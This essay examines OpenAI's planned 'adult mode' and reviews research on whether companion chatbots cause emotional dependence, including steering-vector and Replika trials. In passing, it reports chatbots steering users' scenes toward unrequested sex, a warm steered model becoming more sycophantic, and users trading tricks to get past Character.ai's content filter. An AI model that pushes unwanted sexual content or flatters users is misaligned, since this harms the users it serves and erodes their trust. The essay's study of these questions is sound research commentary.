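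The case for allowing explicit chats is most persuasive for adults who are not emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. A fifty-year-old woman might write an explicit scene with it twice a month and read the funny parts to her husband. The Expert Council was not worried about users like her, and a ban takes away something she enjoys in order to protect other people. Societies sometimes restrict everyone to protect a few, as with prescription painkillers, but usually after someone has measured the harm.

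The best reply to the argument from autonomy is that dependence may weaken a person's ability to choose. Someone who wants to stop and can't is no longer doing what he wants. Mark Cuban raised the possibility of addiction in October 2025, writing, "We just don't know yet how addictive LLMs can be."

There is some evidence that users can lose control in this way. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, a study of the role-play platform Character.ai, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) read Reddit posts by users who called themselves addicted to it. Several posted screen-time records of more than 19 hours in a day, and one described skipping classes to keep chatting. The researchers looked specifically for such posts, so the study doesn't show how common the problem is, and "addiction" was the users' own word. Many of these users were probably young, and some were glad of the escape. The platform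 also filtered sexual content, so the posts are better evidence of compulsive role-play than of any effect specific to explicit chats.

Altman made an exception for users in a mental health crisis, whom he said OpenAI would treat "very differently" from others, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*. But users can be dependent without being in a crisis. They may come back every night, seem to enjoy themselves and renew their subscriptions, which makes them hard to tell apart from satisfied customers.

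Altman's promise to help users achieve their long-term goals "without being paternalistic" is more useful here. OpenAI could let people set a limit on their explicit chats in advance and then enforce it, much as some casinos let gamblers ban themselves. This would help only people who foresaw the problem. Still, the worry that dependence weakens people's ability to choose justifies such safeguards more clearly than it justifies a ban, unless dependence turns out to be common or very hard to reverse.

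### Altman's "sex bot avatar" remark

In August 2025, two months before he announced adult mode, Altman used sexual content as an example of a temptation OpenAI had resisted. On a podcast, the video journalist Cleo Abram asked him for a decision that was best for the world but not for winning. He said OpenAI could do things that would "really juice growth or revenue" but be "very misaligned" with its long-term goal of serving users. Pressed for an example, he said, "Well, we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet." Abram said an avatar would probably increase the time people spent in the app. "Apparently, it does," Altman replied, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*.

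The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because an avatar is an animated character such as Grok's Ani, and adult mode would have produced only text. But Altman's stated objection in August was to features that raise usage at the user's expense, and text can do that too.

Critics had reason to suspect that OpenAI's motive was commercial. The October announcement came amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). Fortune reported that Deutsche Bank analysts had found flat demand for OpenAI subscriptions in Europe. In O'Brien's *Dating chatbot expert* (2025), Zilan Qian, a fellow at Oxford University's China Policy Lab, said that OpenAI earned little from subscriptions and that erotic content would bring it "quick money".

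OpenAI's commercial motive does not refute the argument from autonomy. Publishers sell romance novels for money, and people still read them freely. But the motive does make OpenAI a poor judge of when its customers' use has stopped being voluntary. *Falling in Love With a Chatbot* (2026), a Psychiatric Times commentary co-written by an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, argues that users who feel more attached are more likely to stay and pay. That gives OpenAI a reason to interpret heavy use as enthusiasm.

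### Whether refused users would go elsewhere

People whom ChatGPT refuses can have explicit chats with Grok, Replika or many smaller services. Some also have them with Claude and Gemini, whether or not the rules allow it, according to 404 Media. According to Qian's research, chatbots built for romantic or sexual bonding had about 29 million active users in October 2025, not counting Character.ai or general assistants. If people are going to have explicit chats anyway, they might be safer using a chatbot from a company that employs mental health advisers and has a reputation to lose.

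The small services can be unsafe. Hackers breached one companion site in 2024 and exposed about 1.9 million users, according to Psychiatric Times, and the chats were probably explicit. It is less clear that ChatGPT would also carry a lower risk of dependence. The families' lawsuits are about ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have compared how often users of the different services become dependent.

Some users who are refused explicit chats look for them on other platforms. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about romance with AI, found that complaints often followed when platforms such as Character.ai and Replika seemed to tighten their filters. In these posts, people commonly asked for or recommended other platforms, mostly ones with looser rules on erotica. This is decent evidence that people who complain often want to move, but it doesn't show how many do, and users who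 simply lost interest would have had little reason to post. Kieserman and colleagues found that others stayed and traded tricks for getting past the filter.

Better behavioural evidence comes from a much nastier product, fake sexual images of real people. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) tracked activity after MrDeepfakes, a site for such images, closed. Activity on three other sites rose, and within the one-year study period all three recorded more posting than MrDeepfakes had in its seven years. The researchers concluded that regulatory pressure affected which site people used and when, but not the underlying demand.

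Those users had already sought out a specialist site, so they were unusually determined. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a sexy scene on a whim may simply give up after a refusal. Committed users are therefore likely to switch to another service, but it is unclear whether casual users would.

Casual users matter because ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, about thirty times as many as the specialist chatbots, by Qian's figure. If just 4 percent of them had tried adult mode, that would have been 36 million people, many of whom would never have downloaded a companion app. Qian worried about the harm to real relationships once mainstream chatbots, already prone to flattery, offered explicit content around the clock. The policy analyst Jessica Ji told Nolan that OpenAI might be trying to keep its existing users and also win some from niche services like Replika. If so, adult mode would have drawn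 existing demand away from those services as well as creating new demand.

Nobody has the numbers needed to tell which effect is larger. Suppose 10 million people used adult mode and 3 million of them had switched from riskier services. If switching prevented dependence in four of every thousand people who switched, 12,000 people would be better off. If explicit chats made two of every thousand of the other 7 million dependent, 14,000 would be worse off. The launch would then do slightly more harm than good, even though ChatGPT was the safer service. If 4 million of the 10 million had switched, the same rates would make the launch beneficial.

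The substitution argument therefore depends on how much safer ChatGPT would be than the alternatives, and on what share of adult mode's users would otherwise have had explicit chats elsewhere. OpenAI could estimate that share fairly easily by asking people who request erotica what they do after ChatGPT refuses.

### What users gain from sexual chats

*Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences* (Pearson and Curtis, 2025, Archives of Sexual Behavior) describes how explicit chats might help. It contrasts the polite ChatGPT with uncensored models that people use to act out sexual fantasies. Because a chatbot can take on almost any persona, users may learn things about their desires that they would not have learned with a partner, and may then be more honest with other people. But Pearson and Curtis also suggest that satisfying sex with a chatbot could make users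 less inclined to look for it with humans. They were proposing research, and wrote that no reliable source yet described how or why people used chatbots this way, or whether it helped or hurt them.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people are less embarrassed with a machine. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review, describes an experiment in which students talked to a person face to face, to a person online or to a Replika chatbot. Those who talked to the chatbot worried less about the impression they were making. That might help a man who has never told anyone that he is attracted to men. The commentary in Psychiatric Times accepts that chatbots can relieve sexual shame but calls the relief temporary, and notes the lack of long-term data on psychological harm.

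There is better evidence that chatbots can help with sexual education, but this is a weak argument for adult mode. *Chatbots as frontline educators in sexual reproductive health rights* reports that young adults in a Kenyan study became more confident about discussing their sexual feelings and needs after using a chatbot that taught them about contraception and sexual pleasure. ChatGPT already answers questions about sex, so adults can get this benefit without explicit chats.

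The evidence on explicit chats themselves comes mostly from users' own reports. *Prevalence of AI-Supported Sexual Activities Among Adults in Germany* (Döring, Mikhailova and Mohseni, 2026) reports a survey of 2,658 adults, 375 of whom had had erotic or sexual communication with an AI in the past year. They rated their satisfaction at 3.69 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.40 among those who had watched AI-generated pornography. Gay, bisexual and other non-heterosexual respondents were more likely to have had such exchanges, which the researchers think may reflect a need for safe places to express their sexuality.

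A score of 3.69 suggests that users were fairly pleased. It comes from one question put to a paid online panel, and the survey did not separate sexual from romantic exchanges. More importantly, satisfied users can still be dependent. A user who has stopped seeing his friends because he prefers the chatbot's company might well give it a 5.

In the Character.ai study, Kieserman and colleagues analysed 2,468 descriptions that users had written to create chatbots, along with 2,078 Reddit posts. Among the most popular chatbots, 63 percent had descriptions that set up an intimate relationship with the user. On Reddit, people described being loved and looked after for the first time, if only in a story, or trying out sexual interests such as bondage. One said the platform had helped him move away from other addictions that did real harm. Another had averaged almost seven hours a day on it, hoping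 to cure his loneliness, and found it made him lonelier.

Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common than complaints about too much, but the latter could be serious. The chatbot steered some users' scenes towards sex when they had not asked for it, and one user posted a coercive scene with a warning for other survivors of sexual assault. A setting that adults must switch on would prevent some of this, because people who didn't want explicit content could leave it off.

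These accounts come from people who chose to use a role-play platform and then write about it. The descriptions show what creators wanted from a chatbot, but the researchers did not see the conversations that followed. Company surveys are weaker evidence. Joi AI, which sells AI companions, reported that 60 percent of the adults it surveyed had discovered new sexual interests with AI's help. Vice was rightly suspicious of the figure. Trials in which chatbots reduced loneliness are stronger evidence, but they concern companionship rather than sex.

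Explicit chats probably give many adults pleasure and some of them comfort, which are real benefits, roughly those one expects of entertainment. The larger claims, that they improve people's sexual self-knowledge or their relationships with humans, are plausible but untested.

### Whether sex is the right thing to restrict

If ordinary conversation already makes some people dependent, banning explicit chats may target the wrong feature. After Altman's announcement, Amanda Askell, who works on philosophical questions at the rival AI company Anthropic, wrote that people often conflate AI erotica with AI romantic relationships. She was more worried about the relationships because they could leave users "pretty vulnerable to the AI company".

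Users' public discussions fit her distinction. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities about AI companions, found that sexual role-play was the main topic of less than 8 percent of posts about relationships with chatbots. Companionship and romance were each about six times as common. But some of the communities forbid explicit material, and people may keep their sex lives private. The researchers also gave each post only one topic, so a post about a beloved companion who was also a sexual partner counted as companionship. The study shows that people rarely make sex the main topic of their posts, but it doesn't establish how much sex contributes to the bond.

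Erotica and romance may also be hard to keep apart. Pearson and Curtis noticed that some users who come for erotica stay for something closer to companionship. Alex Cardinell, the founder of the companion service Nomi.ai, told O'Brien that users' platonic relationships with their chatbots may turn romantic. If explicit chats draw more people into the relationships that Askell worries about, her distinction is not a defense of adult mode.

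The fact that ordinary chat makes some people dependent doesn't justify launching adult mode, since OpenAI could equally be consistent by tightening its rules on ordinary chat. In the same week as the erotica announcement, Altman said that a new version of ChatGPT would act more like a friend and be very "human-like" for users who wanted that. By Askell's reasoning, this was more worrying than the erotica, though the erotica got the headlines. OpenAI may also reasonably accept a risk in ordinary chat that it would not accept in adult mode, because ordinary chat helps people with their work, health and homework.

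The consistency argument is more useful for deciding what to restrict than for showing that explicit chats are safe. A chatbot can write an explicit story about two strangers on a train without claiming to love the reader, and it can create a bond without any sex by telling a user every evening how much it missed him. OpenAI could allow explicit stories but not let the chatbot play the user's lover, at least until it has done its research. That would satisfy people who want something to read but disappoint those who want a partner in the scene, who are also the people the council was most worried about.

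## Whether chatbots cause emotional dependence

The council's warning rests on the claim that talking to a chatbot can make a person dependent on it. Researchers have tested parts of that claim in randomised trials, which assign people to conditions by chance, so that any difference in outcome must come from the condition or from luck. The trials give the claim some support, because within a month people become more attached to a chatbot that encourages a relationship than to one that avoids doing so. But no trial has yet shown that chatbots cause full emotional dependence, which includes damage to the rest of a person's life.

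### The OpenAI and MIT studies

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial and a study of ordinary ChatGPT use that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published together in March 2025.

The 981 people in the trial used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They were randomly assigned to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more engaging one. They were also randomly assigned to receive personal prompts, receive non-personal prompts or talk about whatever they liked, which made nine groups.

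To measure emotional dependence, the researchers used the ADS-9, a nine-item questionnaire that psychologists developed for people who depend too much on a partner. The chatbot version includes items on craving, an unhealthy bond and self-deception. It measures emotional dependence more directly than a count of hours does, but it relies on self-reports, and people who are deceiving themselves may not report it.

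By the end, participants were on average less lonely and socialised less. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that these changes were small and that the trial had no group without a chatbot. The drop in loneliness could therefore have had another cause, such as better weather that month.

Differences between the nine groups are better evidence of cause, because participants were assigned to them at random. People given personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but they tended to be less dependent, which does not fit the view that intimate conversation makes people dependent. Voice users did better than text users after the researchers adjusted for how long each person had talked, but this is weaker evidence because participants chose how long to talk.

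The same problem affects the trial's best-known result, that the people who used ChatGPT most were also the most dependent on it, the loneliest and the least sociable. Using ChatGPT more may have made them dependent, or they may have used it more because they already badly needed someone to listen. For example, a man whose marriage is failing might talk to ChatGPT for forty minutes a night because he has nobody else to tell, and score high on dependence at the end of the month, while a contented participant stops after five minutes and scores low. With enough participants like these, longer use would correlate with dependence even if the extra time had no effect.

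Adjusting for participants' initial loneliness helps, but it can't account for a crisis that begins in the second week of the study. To measure the effect of time spent with a chatbot, researchers would have to assign some people to use it for five minutes a day and others for an hour.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) nevertheless uses the trial as its most direct evidence for "path dependence". This is the idea that people who find a chatbot's support better than they expected turn to it more readily next time, and to other people less, even if they are not heavy users. The idea is plausible, but the trial is a poor test of it because every participant used a chatbot.

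The press often reports that the other OpenAI and MIT study covered nearly 40 million interactions. Phang and colleagues report more than 3 million conversations and about 36 million automated classifications, so the press figure probably counts classifications. A language model labelled the conversations, judging for example whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name, and no human read them. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

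The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users. Some were "power users", who had ranked among the thousand heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day, and the rest were a random sample of people who used that mode. The two groups mostly gave similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and slightly more distressed when its voice or personality changed. Only a minority in either group found talking to ChatGPT more comfortable than talking to someone face to face. The survey appeared as a pop-up that people could ignore, so those who answered may not be typical.

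The study's focus on voice also limits how far its findings apply to adult mode, which would have been text only. In a separate sample of about 400,000 conversations, most of the emotional cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text.

Some people inside OpenAI reportedly considered the research too small, which is a fair objection for rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and at that rate a trial of 981 people would include one or two such users. But 981 is a respectable sample for measuring average effects. Even with ten thousand participants, the trial would still have lacked a comparison group, and people would still have chosen how long to talk. OpenAI was also better placed than anyone to run a larger trial.

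### A trial that varied the chatbot's warmth

In December 2025, researchers at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute published *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The trial randomly assigned people to versions of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, that differed in how strongly they were steered towards befriending the user.

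The researchers began with pairs of replies to the same message. In one reply, the chatbot sought a relationship, for instance by joking, professing feelings, claiming experiences of its own or showing a personal interest in the user. In the other, it was formal and distant. The researchers computed a steering vector from about 16,000 such examples. This is a list of numbers that represents the difference between the two styles inside the model.

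A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Partway through the model, the researchers added a multiple of the steering vector:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. Positive values make it warmer and negative values make it colder. The trial used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

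The researchers steered the model instead of simply instructing it to be friendly, because users can talk a model out of an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, the instructed models changed a great deal, while the steered ones hardly changed. In a preliminary study of 297 people, increasing the steering strength, λ, made participants perceive the model as steadily more relationship-seeking, and its replies stayed coherent.

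For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. These participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either their own wellbeing or British government policy, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations.

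Each Friday, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" from 0 to 100, as a measure of separation distress. The average rating was 6.04 points higher among people with the two warm versions than among people with the two cold ones. This is a difference in average ratings, so it doesn't mean that 6 percent more people became distressed. People with the warm versions also felt better understood, by about 10 points, and were slightly more inclined to take their problems to the chatbot or act on its advice.

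Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so the warmer model did cause the extra sadness. But the study compared it with a cold chatbot and measured sadness with a single question, and healthy attachment also produces sadness. The steering also made the model much more sycophantic, so part of the effect may come from having a chatbot that agrees with you.

Kirk and colleagues plotted their results as dose-response curves, which pharmacologists use to show how an effect changes with the amount of a drug. Here the dose is λ. The researchers fitted a curve of the form

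attachment = a + bλ + cλ² + dλ³

and found that b was positive while c and d were negative. Attachment therefore rises as the chatbot gets warmer, peaks at about λ = 0.5 and then falls. The researchers compare this to the unease people feel around robots that look almost human. A chatbot that gushes, or talks about a childhood it never had, may put people off.

They also scored 100 existing models on the same scale. The typical model released in 2025 scored about λ = 0.28, not far below the peak. Ordinary chatbots may already be close to the level of warmth that creates the most attachment, and a chatbot that plays an ardent lover could exceed it. This is a guess, because nobody in the trial had asked for a lover, and people who do ask may not mind such effusive warmth.

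### Why attachment grew while enjoyment fell

In the first conversation, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to about 4 points because participants found the warm versions less engaging over time and the cold ones more engaging. Over the same four weeks, separation distress rose by almost 2 points a week across all the versions, and it rose somewhat faster with warmer versions.

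Kirk and colleagues explain this with a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but people can want something they no longer like, as when a smoker who has stopped enjoying cigarettes keeps buying them. The warm chatbot's jokes and professed feelings may have lost their novelty while users still wanted to keep talking to it.

The researchers reject a more innocent explanation, that the pattern resembles a good marriage, where excitement fades and attachment deepens without being called addiction. They point out that participants also felt less understood as the weeks went by, and that this decline was steeper with the warmer versions. They interpret this as people growing more attached to the chatbot while getting less from it.

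The timing weakens this account, because most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. Sadness at the end of a weekly conversation means something different when there will be no more. Some people may also have been sorry to lose the routine, or the £12 an hour they were paid. These factors don't explain the 6-point difference between the warm and cold versions, because everyone faced the same ending and loss of pay. But they could explain much of the growth in distress over time, which is half of the evidence that liking and wanting diverged.

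The researchers also wanted evidence besides what people said about their feelings. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent did. The moderately warm version received the most goodbyes, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, and the overall difference between warm and cold was not statistically significant.

About 23 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues call a signal of "dependency formation". They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. For people who had both a warm version and personal topics, it was one more in every 11.

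These estimates come closest to measuring the risk of dependence, but they are shaky. The researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the direction they expected. On a conventional two-sided test, the one-in-23 result would have been borderline. The pattern also describes only the direction of change, so someone who became slightly sadder and slightly more bored by the conversations each week would seem to fit it, even if they saw their friends as often as before.

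On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing, the average difference between the warm and cold versions was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. That rules out all but a very small average effect, but not rare and serious harm. If one person in a hundred had got worse by a full standard deviation, the average would have moved by only 0.01 standard deviations.

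The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than the chatbot's warmth. After a month, people who had discussed their own wellbeing had marginally worse emotional health than people who had argued about government policy. But the wellbeing group was no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the researchers suspect that the group missed out on a benefit rather than being directly harmed.

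### Experiments with more reassuring results

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika or to play the New York Times's word games, including Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but that difference had gone by day 21.

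Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers asked participants whether they had carried on, and 65 people in each group answered. In the word-game group, 40 had kept playing, at least for a while, but only 14 in the Replika group had gone back to the app. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites this result to argue that AI companions aren't inherently addictive. The result is fair evidence that most people who are paid to try a companion don't become addicted.

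But continued use is a measure of habit, which is not necessarily dependence. The six people who told the researchers they were still using Replika might include someone who could not do without it. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial would also probably have missed any average effect smaller than about half a standard deviation. Most effects in the larger trials are well below that.

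In the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives, and they mostly described those effects as good. Guingrich and Graziano still find this worrying, because people who badly want company are the most inclined to believe a chatbot has a mind. The participants' positive reports don't rule out dependence, since people in the early stages of a dependent relationship often think it is doing them good.

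A five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, summarised by Guingrich and Graziano, separates attachment from dependence more directly. In it, 89 people were asked to talk to a general chatbot every day about emotional or social matters, while 60 others used AI and the internet as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. The study was small, but its result is what one would expect if people become attached easily and become dependent less often or more slowly.

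Other experiments found a clear short-term benefit. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people rate their loneliness before and after 15 minutes of some activity. Talking to an AI companion lowered loneliness by about 7 points out of 100, roughly as much as chatting online with another person. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and sitting alone doing nothing made people lonelier. Only 54 people talked to the companion and 46 to a person. The researchers had excluded about half of their recruits, mostly for misunderstanding a question, but the results held with these people included.

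In a longer experiment, people talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day for a week and felt less lonely after every session. A control group that only filled in a daily questionnaire became less lonely over the week at least as fast. So each session seems to have brought relief that didn't build up from day to day. A later version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes the benefit as "momentary reductions" in loneliness.

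De Freitas and colleagues then tested why companions reduce loneliness. A caring companion lowered it by 8.7 points and a businesslike assistant by 2.1, while a bot limited to tasks like arithmetic and unit conversion did not lower it. Most of the companion's advantage came from making people feel heard. This may also explain why people became attached to Kirk's warm versions, which made them feel understood. If so, it will be hard to build a companion that comforts people without making them attached to it.

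None of these experiments measured dependence, and in the week-long one the software removed explicit messages before they reached the model. If a lonely user feels less lonely after each session, the chatbot could be a harmless comfort, or he could be learning that it is the quickest way to feel better and that he will have to return the next day.

### Studies that followed users for a year

Dependence might take longer than a month to develop. In the studies that run for a year, researchers cannot assign people to use or avoid a chatbot, so they follow people who made that choice themselves.

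Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Their results depended on how they measured loneliness. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later turned to chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

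Both findings could be true. People's answers about how isolated they feel may shift with their mood within months, whereas their sense of connection to family and friends probably changes slowly. Alternatively, the single question may be a noisier measure and the first finding a fluke. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds* adds that the data are observational and self-reported. Finding that chatbot use came before loneliness is stronger evidence of causation than finding only that they occur together, but a bereavement can lead someone first to a chatbot and then into deeper loneliness.

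The journal published *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* online on 23 March 2026, the same week OpenAI halted adult mode, citing a lack of empirical evidence. The paper gives no reason to revise that assessment.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it most intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship a year later and to tell it more about themselves. People who kept up this kind of use had lower wellbeing, and spending less time with other people in person explained most of the difference.

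This is the best evidence so far for displacement, the step in the employees' argument where chatbot use replaces time with other people, but the effect is small. Users whose later chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive had about 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact. Each standard deviation of contact was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing, and multiplying the two gives a loss of roughly 0.02 standard deviations in wellbeing. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because the researchers measured later chatbot use and time with people in the same survey. For example, someone who moves to a town where they know nobody will have fewer people to see and more time to use a chatbot.

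Nearly two thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did. Of the 439 people who answered, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using Character.AI, so they were able to give it up despite the platform's reputation for being addictive.

HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that compared Replika users' Reddit posts over time with those of matched, similar people. The Replika users wrote more about their relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The article calls this causal evidence, which is too strong, because matching can only remove differences that show up in the data. When the same researchers interviewed 18 active users of AI companions, people often said they had turned to a companion after a bereavement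 or a breakup, or when they were lonely. Someone whose partner has just left may well have posted like everyone else on Reddit until that week, and the breakup could then lead them both to start using Replika and to write sadder posts.

### Who is most at risk

Loneliness is the most obvious risk factor, and Folk and Dunn's broader measure suggests that it also leads people to use chatbots in the first place. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who were lonelier at the start had worse outcomes at the end, but they might well have had a worse month than the other participants even without ChatGPT. AI companions will therefore attract many people who are already struggling, so a high rate of distress among users is to be expected even if the product is harmless.

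The amount of use is a poor guide on its own. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that use did not directly predict loneliness, but that neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use mattered. Two people who each spend an hour a day with a companion chatbot may therefore be in quite different positions if one lives with other people and the other has only the chatbot for company.

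How much people tell a chatbot about themselves may also matter. In *Living with AI Companions*, users who continued to disclose a lot about themselves had lower wellbeing. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* notes that disclosure between humans usually has the opposite effect, and quotes Zhang's description of AI companionship as a "social snack". A friend who hears a secret may share one in return or offer help later. But people probably confide most when things are going badly, so low wellbeing may lead to the disclosure.

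Guingrich and Graziano tested whether vulnerable people are affected more by comparing 31 Replika participants who scored worse on mental health, loneliness, self-esteem and similar measures with the other 47. Contrary to their expectations, the vulnerable group reported no greater effect on their social lives. Lonelier people also didn't see the chatbot as more humanlike, although people who said they wanted company did. This difference makes sense, since some lonely people have given up on company and may not look for it from a machine either. But 31 people are too few to settle whether vulnerable users are at greater risk, and someone in a severe crisis is unlikely to sign up for a three-week study with daily screenshots.

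*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* raises the possibility that AI companions act as a lifeline for students in acute distress. The people whom dependence could harm most may also get the most comfort from chatbots, which makes it hard to defend a rule that simply excludes them.

### How large the effects are and how long they last

In the trials, the average effects of talking to a chatbot were small. A few minutes a day added about 6 points of sadness on a 100-point scale when the chatbot was warm, and did not measurably change health. It also relieved loneliness, but the relief wore off by the next day. Most participants could evidently do without the chatbot.

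A small average effect can still mean many people are harmed when a product is as widely used as ChatGPT. Kirk's estimate of one extra person in 23 showing the early pattern amounts to about 400,000 for every 10 million people who move from a cold chatbot to a warm one. If only one in a hundred of those 400,000 became dependent, that would be about 4,000 people. The one-in-a-hundred rate is hypothetical, because no study has followed people with the early pattern to see how many become dependent.

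The trials also provide little evidence about heavy use. Participants typically talked to a chatbot for five to twenty minutes a day, for at most five weeks, and many weren't particularly looking for a companion. The Character.AI users who posted screen-time records of 19 hours had chosen their chatbot and kept using it for their own reasons. No ethics committee would let researchers assign people to use a chatbot that much.

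How long the effects last is just as uncertain. In Kirk's trial, a single conversation with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on people's wish for AI companionship a month later, whereas a month of daily conversations raised it by about 6 points. That suggests the effect builds with repetition. But the researchers measured the increase on the last day, so it may have faded within a week after the conversations stopped.

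## Whether sexual content makes dependence worse

The dependence argument for halting adult mode holds only if explicit chats make people more dependent than ordinary chats already do. No study has tested this directly. Surveys link romantic and sexual use of chatbots to slightly worse mental health and less stable relationships, but they don't separate sexual use from romantic use, and people who were already struggling may be more likely to use chatbots this way. Based on the smaller studies, I think sexual content deepens the bond for some users who already treat a chatbot as a partner, and adds little attachment for those who use it as pornography.

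### The same chatbot with and without sex

Imagine a woman who has made ChatGPT her boyfriend. It remembers her day, asks about her sister and tells her that it loves her, but it changes the subject when a scene turns sexual. Now give her an equally affectionate version that carries on with the scene. The dependence argument against explicit chat is about the difference between these two versions:

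added risk = P(dependence with warm, explicit chat) − P(dependence with equally warm chat without sex)

P is the probability that the same user becomes dependent. The warmth has to be equal because warmth alone increases attachment, as Kirk's steering-vector trial showed. The time she spends must be free to vary, because if explicit chats make her dependent by getting her to chat for longer, holding her hours constant would exclude that effect.

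Pearson and Curtis noticed that some people who come for erotica stay for companionship, so launching adult mode could also have led more people to use ChatGPT for companionship. Any dependence that followed would be a real effect of the launch, but part of it would come from romance, which people already find in ChatGPT. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and three of them had used ChatGPT.

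The answer also depends on what counts as dependence. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* combines a behavioural element, such as losing control and relapsing, with a relational one, a feeling of one-sided intimacy. Explicit chats could increase the first without increasing the second. A man who can't stop spending three hours a night on erotic scenes has a problem, but if another program's scenes would do just as well, he doesn't have the dependence the Expert Council warned about, which is relying on ChatGPT for emotional support.

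### How sex could strengthen the bond

People tend to repeat what rewards them. Sexual pleasure is a strong and immediate reward, and relief from stress is a reward too. An 18-year-old man in Chen and Hiniker's study would come to his AI companion after a long day, tell it briefly what had happened and then ask to talk about sex. Someone who does this every evening may learn to open the app whenever he feels bad, and could start using it for comfort as well as sex. Or he may learn to open it only when he is aroused, which is closer to a pornography habit.

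A chatbot can also match a user's tastes unusually closely. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. One user wanted a very specific sexual interaction and believed that nothing else could have provided it. Another couldn't find what they wanted on pornography sites. A habit is harder to give up when it has no substitute, so people with rare tastes might be at greater risk of dependence.

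Chatbots tailor the partner's character to the user, as well as the sex. Kieserman and colleagues quote a Character.AI user who expected never to find a partner as perfect as the chatbot had been. A chatbot can create that expectation without writing anything explicit.

Sex with a chatbot may also create a bond, as sex often does between people. One person in Shen's study grew frustrated with Character.AI's filter, moved to an unfiltered service and developed what they called a masturbation addiction. They remembered feeling included, as if they were really with the character. Unlike a pornographic video, a chatbot can respond during the scene and mention it the next morning, which makes the sex part of a shared history.

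The last mechanism is secrecy, which keeps other people from noticing a problem and may leave the user with only the chatbot to talk to about that part of their life. A 20-year-old man in Chen and Hiniker's study, who valued being able to have sex with his AI companion, hated lying to his friends about it but couldn't stop using it. However, his friends were artists who objected to AI of any kind, so he would have had to hide a non-sexual companion too. Another man said the worst part of his relationship with ChatGPT was that he couldn't tell anyone, because they would think he was crazy. Romance with a chatbot is already embarrassing, so it is unclear how much more people would hide if it were also explicit.

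### When explicit chat works like pornography

The 18-year-old who went straight to sex was not much interested in his companion as a partner. He did most of the talking and didn't ask how it felt. After his exams, he no longer needed it, and he later wished he had never started. He seems to have used it for relief during a stressful few months, which doesn't look like lasting dependence.

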